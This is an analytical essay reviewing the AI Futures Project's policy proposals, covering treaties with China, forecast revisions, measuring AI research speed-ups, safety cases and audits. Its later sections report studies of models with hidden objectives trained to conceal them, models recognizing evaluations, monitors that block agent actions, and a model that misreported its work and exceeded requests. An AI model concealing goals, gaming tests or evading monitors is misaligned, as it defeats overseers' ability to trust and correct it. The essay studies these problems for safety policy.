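Alexander gives several reasons not to stretch the deal over many decades. Arms control agreements tend to fail. Russia suspended New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer deal would also give a secret project more time to succeed.

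Training AI also gets cheaper over time. One reader estimated that hardware and software each improve 100- to 1,000-fold in a decade. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost between $1 million and $10 million after five years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller data centers. The plan's restrictions on algorithm research would slow this trend but not stop it. A very long delay would also leave people exposed to wars and pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent.

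The authors want to go as fast as they can without giving up safety. But a government that fears the deal is about to fail might raise the ceiling too early. The plan allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved, but political pressure would favor ending it sooner.

### Would either country agree?

Semafor wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", because world leaders in it suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo's published reply was instead about whether a more optimistic message would sell better. He said the goal was careful analysis and that he hoped "more savvy people" could make a plan inspiring. The authors largely concede that the plan is unlikely, putting the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

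Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Good inspections wouldn't settle this dispute, because the two sides would be arguing about who gets what.

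The authors would say that the United States would give up less than it seems, because they expect the winner of a race to have only a small lead and no intention of using it to slow down. This argument should persuade a president who already worries about losing control of AI, but one who doesn't would see the plan as a large concession to China. Friedman's objection is hard to answer unless the American government first changes its mind about the danger.

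Chinese leaders might have their own reasons to refuse the agreement. One reader argued that the authors treat China as a single actor, and that a deal that made ordinary Chinese people richer might leave Xi Jinping and his circle with less power. Another replied that those leaders would be in more danger if they lost the race.

Csaba Tóth, who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post, thought the US government might take over the AI companies instead. Voters dislike the companies, and a candidate who promised to seize them would have a simpler message than one who promised a treaty. A government that owned the companies could still make a verified deal with China, but government ownership would give a few people control of the most powerful AIs, which the plan is meant to prevent.

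Kokotajlo compares the deal more to US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War than to a treaty. The two countries had been close to enemies, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project the whole time, but their staffs were in constant contact about a shared problem. He also thinks each country has a reason to hold back that didn't exist with nuclear weapons, because its own AIs could turn on it or help its leader become a dictator. He now wants domestic rules to come first.

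### Plan S

Plan S, another of the authors' alternatives, is to shut down AI development. They take it seriously, and one of them wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". They mainly worry that the agreement would eventually break down and the race would resume, with little gained from the delay.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a similar proposal from another group, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the number of computing operations in any training run and ban research that leads toward superintelligence, but people could keep using today's AI. Under Plan A, most of the research that this agreement bans would be published.

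A reader suggested making a shutdown harder to reverse by destroying many existing chips, the chip factories, and the machines that make the most advanced chips. Rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. As evidence, another reader cited China's attempt to build one type of these machines. The attempt began around 2019, and the government's target for making working chips is 2028. Plan S as written apparently lets chip production continue, and a third reader thought this could make the plan worse than no shutdown, because the eventual race would involve far more computing power.

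An author replied that dismantling the industry might be at least as good as Plan A, but would make secret projects more dangerous. A country with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little in a world full of open data centers, but might have the only advanced AI in a world without them. The reader answered that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories probably wouldn't cheat, and that spies would probably find anyone who did. Neither could show the other was wrong, and the author said the project's own model didn't settle the question.

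They would also have to decide how to use the extra decades. Some readers wanted to use them to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetic engineering, so that a wiser generation could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. One author doubted that this could reach most people within about 40 years. He also wasn't sure it would help much, because many of the people now racing to build superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent.

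## Do the recommendations hold if the forecast is wrong?

The AI Futures Project bases most of its recommendations on one prediction, that AI will soon take over AI research and speed it up enormously. The authors have changed their minds several times about how soon this will happen, and some critics doubt it will happen at all. Several of the recommendations would be sensible even if the prediction is wrong, but most of the expensive ones would not be.

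### The dates and how they moved

In November 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* to stress that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median. A forecaster might, for example, give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2030.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028.

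| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Strong AGI here means an AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The automated coder comes before the superhuman AI researcher, so the last row implies that both men now expect automated coding by the end of 2027.

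The April change came partly from new measurements and partly from judgment. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered his threshold for automated coding. He had thought an AI would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, and he now thought tasks that take one year would be enough.

The November change was much more abrupt. METR had studied Anthropic from inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive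 in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause.

They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR was also uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the argument that matters most for what happens next.

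Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he argues that a plan is bad if it can't be ready by then or if it fails when such an AI arrives later. This seems the right standard, given that forecasts have moved by years in both directions since 2025.

### How accurate was the story?

The authors grade their forecast by comparing how fast each quantity has changed with how fast it changes in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average over individual predictions was 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall figure at 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, companies would have an automated coder in mid-2027.

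Individual predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.

Their prediction of how much AI would speed up research scored badly in February. They explained in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, because METR hadn't yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By November, they put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, and it had become their main reason for expecting automation sooner. A grade for overall pace is therefore a weak guide to when AI will automate research.

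Errors about companies and governments may matter more for policy than errors about test scores. The scenario gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, but by early 2026 the authors thought the leading American company was at most two months ahead. A smaller lead strengthens the case for rules that cover all the companies, rather than relying on one company to slow down by itself. In the scenario, China also merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as the authors know, it has not done so.

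AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology eerily accurate. He has conceded that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. The recommendations depend heavily on predictions of how presidents, companies and the public would behave, the kind he mostly got wrong.

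### The trouble with the original model

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. Much of it concerned how the model extended METR's measurements of task horizons into the future. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit within 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at that point.

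If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, today's horizon has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and AI needs ten doublings to automate coding, which would take about 33 months. If today's horizon were 64 times shorter, AI would need 16 doublings, but they would take only about 41 months. The six extra doublings would add eight months, compared with two and a half years if every doubling took five months. The critic titotal argued that AI 2027 had far too little evidence for such an influential assumption, and that a graph its authors had shared didn't match their model.

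The authors have since acknowledged an error in the graph. In their February grading, they found that task horizons had grown at 66% of the graph's pace, but at 104% of the pace in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

They have also replaced the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what task horizon would correspond to automated coding, and that different views about whether the trend accelerates can produce vastly different dates. They now also extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue. In August all three methods gave similar dates. That agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the authors chose the inputs and acknowledge that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

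The original model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. The critique is a good reason to ignore the precise dates in *AI 2027*, but it doesn't show that automation is far away. The November forecast also relies much more on evidence from inside a company.

Ramez Naam raises a newer objection about that kind of evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He thinks the original scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

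Naam and METR could both be right. Researchers might work much faster by giving an AI hundreds of short tasks and checking the results, even if they can't trust it with a long one. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do long tasks too, so Naam's figures are stronger evidence against full automation in 2027 than against a speed-up today.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more fundamentally with AI 2027. They compare AI to electricity, and expect it to change the economy profoundly but slowly. They expect this to take time because companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change. American air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although its drawbacks are well known.

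A commenter who works for a metal smelter in Peru made a similar point to the AI Futures Project. AI can help him prepare regulatory filings, but it doesn't make the government issue permits faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, which gives governments time to respond. They want policy to focus on resilience, society's ability to cope with harms that nobody predicted. They don't think AI that improves itself would lead to superintelligence, because a better design doesn't remove the obstacles outside the system. They also think people can control AIs without solving alignment, and that doing so isn't particularly hard.

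Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes several of their claims, including those about slow adoption, limits on the speed of progress, and control without alignment. They felt he had mostly talked past them.

The smelter example doesn't show that *AI 2027* is wrong, because OpenBrain uses its AIs for its own research, on its own computers, and can start the day they finish training. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay job losses and robot factories, but not necessarily Agent-4. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that AI research needs feedback from the real world, which computers can't speed up much. If so, Agent-4 would run short of useful evidence long before it became a superintelligence. Nobody has tested this yet, because no company has fully automated its research.

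### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop where people tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they failed. Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini organized and first drafted. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* endorses these policies:

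- Developers of frontier AIs should have to disclose their safety measures, and should explain in detail why they think their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should test models during training as well as at the end.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent safety researchers need legal safe harbors.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI and evaluate models.
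- Current AIs shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Companies and governments should invest in alignment research, but treat every AI as possibly misaligned.

Both camps also think rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. They want the public to learn quickly about capabilities, incidents and the rules that companies give their models. So people who reject the forecast still support much of the 2024 op-ed and the case against secrecy.

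The statement doesn't mention a pause, limits on computing power or a treaty with China. Some of its predictions are also out of date. All five authors expected strong AGI to arrive after 2028, but the AI 2027 authors are no longer confident that it will. The policies still hold because nobody had used that date to justify them.

### Scenario scrutiny

When the authors write a story to test a policy, they ask at each step what happens next and whether anyone in it is failing to act in their own interest for no good reason. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls it a big red flag if nobody can write a plausible story in which the policy solves the hard problems.

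The main example is legal liability. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. The law might prevent some risky products early on. But it would barely affect OpenBrain's choice in 2027 between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead over DeepCent, because a company that expects superintelligence or defeat within months has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

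The method also changed the authors' plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realized that much of the technology for checking such a deal didn't exist, so they went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash program to develop it.

The liability example also shows that the method's conclusions depend too much on the story chosen. If the main danger is that criminals misuse AI, the courts will still be working afterwards, and liability gives companies a good reason to take care. The authors accept this. They say a good story is necessary for a policy but not sufficient, and that the biggest risk is becoming attached to one story. People also tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail.

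Brookings (2020) warned of the same problem in national security planning, where a first estimate is more likely to distort later ones if planners use only one scenario. One remedy is to start with several scenarios. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written for British policymakers, combines six uncertainties into five futures. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

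A scenario's writer can also make a policy work by giving someone the necessary power without saying so. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that every scenario makes assumptions about who can decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without being forced to. Plan A has this problem because it depends on an unusually wise American government.

### Three possible futures

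The table applies the same test to the main recommendations in three futures. In the first, AI automates AI research by 2028. In the second, this happens in the 2040s. In the third, AI helps researchers but never makes progress much faster.

| Recommendation | By 2028 | In the 2040s | Slight speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish specs, prompts and safety cases | Useful if updates are fast | Useful | Useful |
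| Report internal capabilities and research speed-ups | Urgent | Gives years of warning | Shows that stricter rules aren't needed |
| Protect whistleblowers | Useful until AI replaces the staff | Useful | Useful |
| Build government expertise | Has to start now | Useful | Useful |
| Log executives' use of AI and limit their permissions | Urgent | Good practice | Good practice |
| Develop ways to verify an agreement | Probably ready late | Time to do it well | Mostly wasted |
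| Keep new models out of AI research for nine months | Large delay | Small effect at first | Small effect |
| Pause, or cap computing power for research | Gains time | Very costly for little benefit | Very costly for little benefit |
| Agree on a slowdown with China | Needed, but hard to reach in time | Many years too early | Hard to justify |

The recommendations in the first five rows impose little burden if the forecast is wrong. A company that already has a spec can publish it with almost no effort, and a whistleblower law places very little burden on a careful company. Kokotajlo's proposal to let ten thousand outside researchers use internal models is an exception among the transparency measures, because it creates many more chances for someone to steal secrets. The proposal would be hard to defend if those models were only slightly better than the public ones.

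Speed-up reports are especially valuable because they help in all three futures and would show governments which one they were in. If the AI R&D progress multiplier stayed near 1.2 for five years, Congress could safely ignore most of the other proposals. Without the reports, it would have to rely on forecasts, which can change by a year or more in a single update.

Verification research is cheap insurance. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, while four American companies planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026. Most of the money would be wasted if nobody ever needed an agreement, but a government that waits until it needs one can't recover the lost time.

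The case for slowing down depends much more on the forecast, but it can hold even if the forecast is probably wrong. Suppose a one-year slowdown would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by five percentage points if AI were about to automate research, and do nothing otherwise. If there were a 20% chance that automation was that close, the slowdown would cut the overall risk by one percentage point, which many people would think worth a large sacrifice.

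But the same calculation justifies another slowdown every year after, for as long as forecasters keep giving the same 20% estimate. If automation arrives in the 2040s, the country could lose much of its progress and its lead over China before the danger begins. A government could avoid this by tying strict rules to what AIs can already do and letting the rules expire if progress stalls. The nine-month wait already adjusts partly to the pace of progress, because it delays research most when models are improving fastest. Fixed limits on computing power don't adjust, so they are a poor permanent policy for someone unsure about the forecast.

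The agreement with China makes sense only if powerful AI arrives within a fairly narrow range of dates. If AI improves slowly, models might take decades to reach Plan A's ceiling, so the ceiling would not restrict them for a long time. But the United States would have to publish its companies' research and open its data centers to Chinese inspectors from the start. It would give up a large advantage to prevent something that might not happen for 20 years, and the agreement might well collapse before then.

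Plan A could also come too late, because its deal isn't made until 2029. If the authors' November forecast is right, a superhuman AI researcher will exist before then. The two governments would have to halt development first, with only crude checks, and work out how to verify the halt properly afterwards.

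## Which research questions do the recommendations leave open?

Several recommendations depend on measuring how much AI speeds up research, checking that a model follows its spec, and telling a strong safety case from a weak one. Nobody can yet do any of these well. Researchers worked on all three problems in 2025 and 2026, but few of their results are reliable enough for a regulator to use.

### Measuring the speed-up

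Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The evidence about Anthropic itself looks very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of 130 research staff | March 2026 | Median estimate of about 4 times the output |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | May 2026 | More than 80% |
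| The company's judgment in its risk report | August 2026 | Significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast |
| Share of research that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26% |
| METR's estimate from inside the company | November 2026 | About 2 times the old pace, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The poll result comes from gentic.news, and the August judgment from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

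All of these figures could be correct. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7. A fourfold speed-up has to cover two thirds of the work to double the overall pace, so the staff could have been right about their output in March, and the company right in August that its research was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

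People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. The 19% is out of date because the trial used tools from early 2025, but the misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust staff polls about how much time AI saves. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the new results probably understated the benefit.

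Anthropic's 26% comes from an index based on Claude's ratings, not employees' impressions. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then examined how each kind of task gets done, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people). At level 4, Claude does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

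Claude rates its own role in the work for Anthropic's index, which is awkward. People could recheck a sample of the ratings by hand, and Anthropic thinks that other companies could build the same index with outside validation, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The larger problem is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast the company advances. If Claude took over a task and did it no faster than a person, the index would rise but research wouldn't speed up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that AIs could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the direction. Progress might then become enormously faster with nothing rated level 5, which is more worrying.

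Companies can also compare AIs and people on the same research problem. Fist and colleagues report that on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%, with five to seven days each. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single problem with a numerical score, and much of AI research has no such score. Research judgment is harder to test. In April 2026, Anthropic's best model chose a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of comparisons, up from 51% for an earlier model the previous November.

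The most informative study would randomize whole research teams. For three months, a company could let half its teams use its newest model and restrict the other half to models at least nine months old, with the same computing power for every team. Outside graders who didn't know which models each team had used would then measure how much its discoveries improved training. This would also show how much the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would slow research before anyone made it law. The study would slow the company down a little, and a single lucky discovery could distort the result, so several companies would have to run it. In the meantime, METR suggests tracking how efficient a company's algorithms become and how much it spends on research. Those figures are easier to collect, but they can't be used to distinguish AI's contribution from the effect of a bigger budget.

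### Checking a model against its spec

The AI Futures Project also wants people to red-team published specs to prevent coups. Red-teamers can find a bad rule by reading the spec, but they have to test the model to find out whether it follows the rules.

Testing whether a model follows its spec already works fairly well for ordinary rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took more than 100 statements from developers' published specs and used AIs to write prompts testing each one and to judge the answers. It tested 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Anyone with access to a model can run such tests. But they only sample responses to ordinary requests, and a model with a hidden loyalty would follow the spec on almost all of those.

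The best-known experiment on hidden goals is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would like, including things the graders liked by mistake, such as chocolate in recipes. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI investigator, which solved it in 13% of its attempts. When another AI combined the findings of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%.

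These results are encouraging for inspectors who have full access, but less so for the public, which can only talk to a model. Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The teams also knew that something was wrong, and nobody had tampered with the training data they searched, whereas the chief executive in Kastner's scenario has the logs altered. A partial remedy in OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 is to store records of AI agents' actions where nobody can edit them afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also wants companies to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has touched, such as data it generated for training another model. It had accidents in mind, but auditors would need the same records to find out who had made a model disloyal.

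Audits will also flag some models that have no hidden loyalty. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models have one, and that an audit catches 75% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The audit would catch 15 disloyal models, miss five and raise 49 false alarms. About three quarters of its alarms would be false, so an alarm could justify a closer look at a model but not much more. A government would need to know both error rates before it required audits by law. The experiment with the four teams gives no false alarm rate, because the teams had no clean model to audit.

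### Models that recognize tests

An audit also loses much of its value if the model knows it is being audited. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Later models are probably better at it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track how often their models recognize tests and to set a level at which work must stop.

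A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently. Mowshowitz, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before going beyond their requests. So tests still catch real problems, but they are least reliable for a model like Agent-4, which has a reason to look good and is clever enough to do so.

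Developers can get around part of this problem by watching models at work instead. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at a time. A monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked roughly 21,000 of about a billion that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These figures don't measure how many bad actions both monitors missed. Anthropic could estimate that by planting harmless violations among the real work and counting how many the monitors caught. Outside evaluators could plant the violations.

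A similar approach would give better evidence about hidden loyalties. Independent teams would audit perhaps 20 models as capable as the best commercial ones, without knowing which of them had a planted loyalty. The organizers would vary how much access each team had and publish the misses and false alarms. The results might still be too optimistic, because a loyalty planted by researchers could be easier to find than one designed by a very capable AI.

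### What a safety case can prove

Engineers in other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to a specific context, so an argument that a model is safe for customers to use as a chatbot is little evidence that it is safe to use for research inside the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended safety cases to developing an AI as well as deploying it.

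OpenAI adopted a version of this on September 28, 2026. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Several senior people would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines don't cover what happens to a model after this stage, inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz doubted that these measures would be enough but thought they would be far ahead of current practice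 if OpenAI followed through.

By November 18, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. Everyone involved belongs to OpenAI, so the process doesn't show whether an outsider would reach the same conclusion from the same documents.

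METR has tested that on a published case. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of how well the model could work alone had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

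METR found several faults in this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 0.1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only with those five, then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The question also appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but its conclusion was right. METR had run its own tests, and the public had used the model for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

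A law that required adequate evidence would therefore have held up a model that was probably safe. The delay could have been short, since Anthropic could have fixed the survey in a few days with finer answer choices and more respondents. Timing is a bigger problem. The official review began on March 6 and METR delivered it on April 27, long after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication, though it let METR publish without redactions. If the review had legal force, the reviewer would need to start before the model was in use, and the developer could not have a veto over publication.

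The faults METR found have appeared in safety cases before. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that the plane's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A survey about abilities that the company doesn't expect to see is prone to the same mistake. Regulators of aircraft and power plants can at least compare a safety case with records from decades of accidents, which nobody can do for a new model.

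This suggests that the law can reasonably require a safety case and an independent review, and can stop a company whose case has an obvious gap, but it would be unwise to treat an approved case as proof that a model is safe. OpenAI wants international standards to define what counts as high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. That would help reviewers agree, but they could still all be wrong. Existing law also covers only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, applies its risk assessments to models deployed outside the company, but to internal models only in some cases.

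### How far risk estimates diverge

Assessors would need much more than a sound argument to apply the AI Futures Project's risk limit, because they would have to distinguish a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2%. Anthropic's survey could only show whether people's answers were above or below 50%.

A regulator can't get the number from experience either. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% per company per month, it would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe. With three companies, that takes more than eight years, and the models would change many times in that period. Assessors would have to rely on judgment, and informed people disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) argue about existential risks for several months. At the end, the median expert put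 the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument had hardly brought the two groups closer, though the estimates themselves are now old. Even within the AI Futures Project, estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator differ by a factor of ten.

The proposal deals with disagreement between assessors by taking a weighted average of their risk estimates, which gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the weights. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.55%, and the company has to slow down. If the government gives the first assessor a weight of 70%, the average falls to 0.97% and the company may carry on, even though its model hasn't changed. The project had good reason to move away from this option in the autumn.

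Researchers could find out fairly cheaply whether assessors deserve more trust. Several teams would receive the same confidential evidence about a model and separately write down their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They would also make predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether the model will try to leave its test environment in the next three months. If the teams' risk estimates were close together and their short-term predictions were accurate, a numerical limit would become more defensible. Otherwise, the limit should stay out of the law. Bad short-term predictions would be strong evidence against trusting the assessors, though good ones wouldn't prove that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction.

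### What should start a slowdown, and what should end it

A government that wants to slow AI down only when necessary has to decide what result would make a slowdown necessary. Fist and colleagues want officials to set thresholds for automated research but leave the numbers for later. The most obvious measure is the AI R&D progress multiplier. If the law required a slowdown at a multiplier of 2, METR's November estimate would have been too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic had reached it. The index has smaller reported error bars, but the company's own model does the rating. The index can also change quickly. Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, so an annual measurement could miss the whole change.

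OpenAI already has a rule for this kind of uncertainty, on a much smaller scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when a monitor reports a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. A government could apply a similar rule to research speed. If the top of the plausible range for a company's speed passed the limit, the company would have perhaps a month to show that the true figure was lower, and would have to slow down if it failed. This would cause some unnecessary slowdowns, but it would also give companies a strong reason to measure their speed properly, which they lack today.

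OpenAI proposed on November 30 that developers agree on capability thresholds and not cross one until they have shown that their safeguards are sufficient, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, as Pachocki had suggested. He concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced.

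Deciding when to end a slowdown is harder than deciding when to start one. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", but it did not publish a figure for how much would be enough. The company had to pause again less than a month after starting the run, so the evidence that satisfied it in August did not show that its controls would hold.

A slowdown that began because research seemed too fast should end quickly if better measurements show that it wasn't. If research really is that fast, the blind audits described above are the most concrete test of when a company can speed up again. For example, the government might allow it once outside teams had found 19 of 20 planted loyalties with few false alarms, and monitors had caught nearly all the planted violations in real work. Companies should not see the audits in advance, because they could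 train their models to pass them. Each much more capable model would need new audits, since a method that works on one model may fail on the next.

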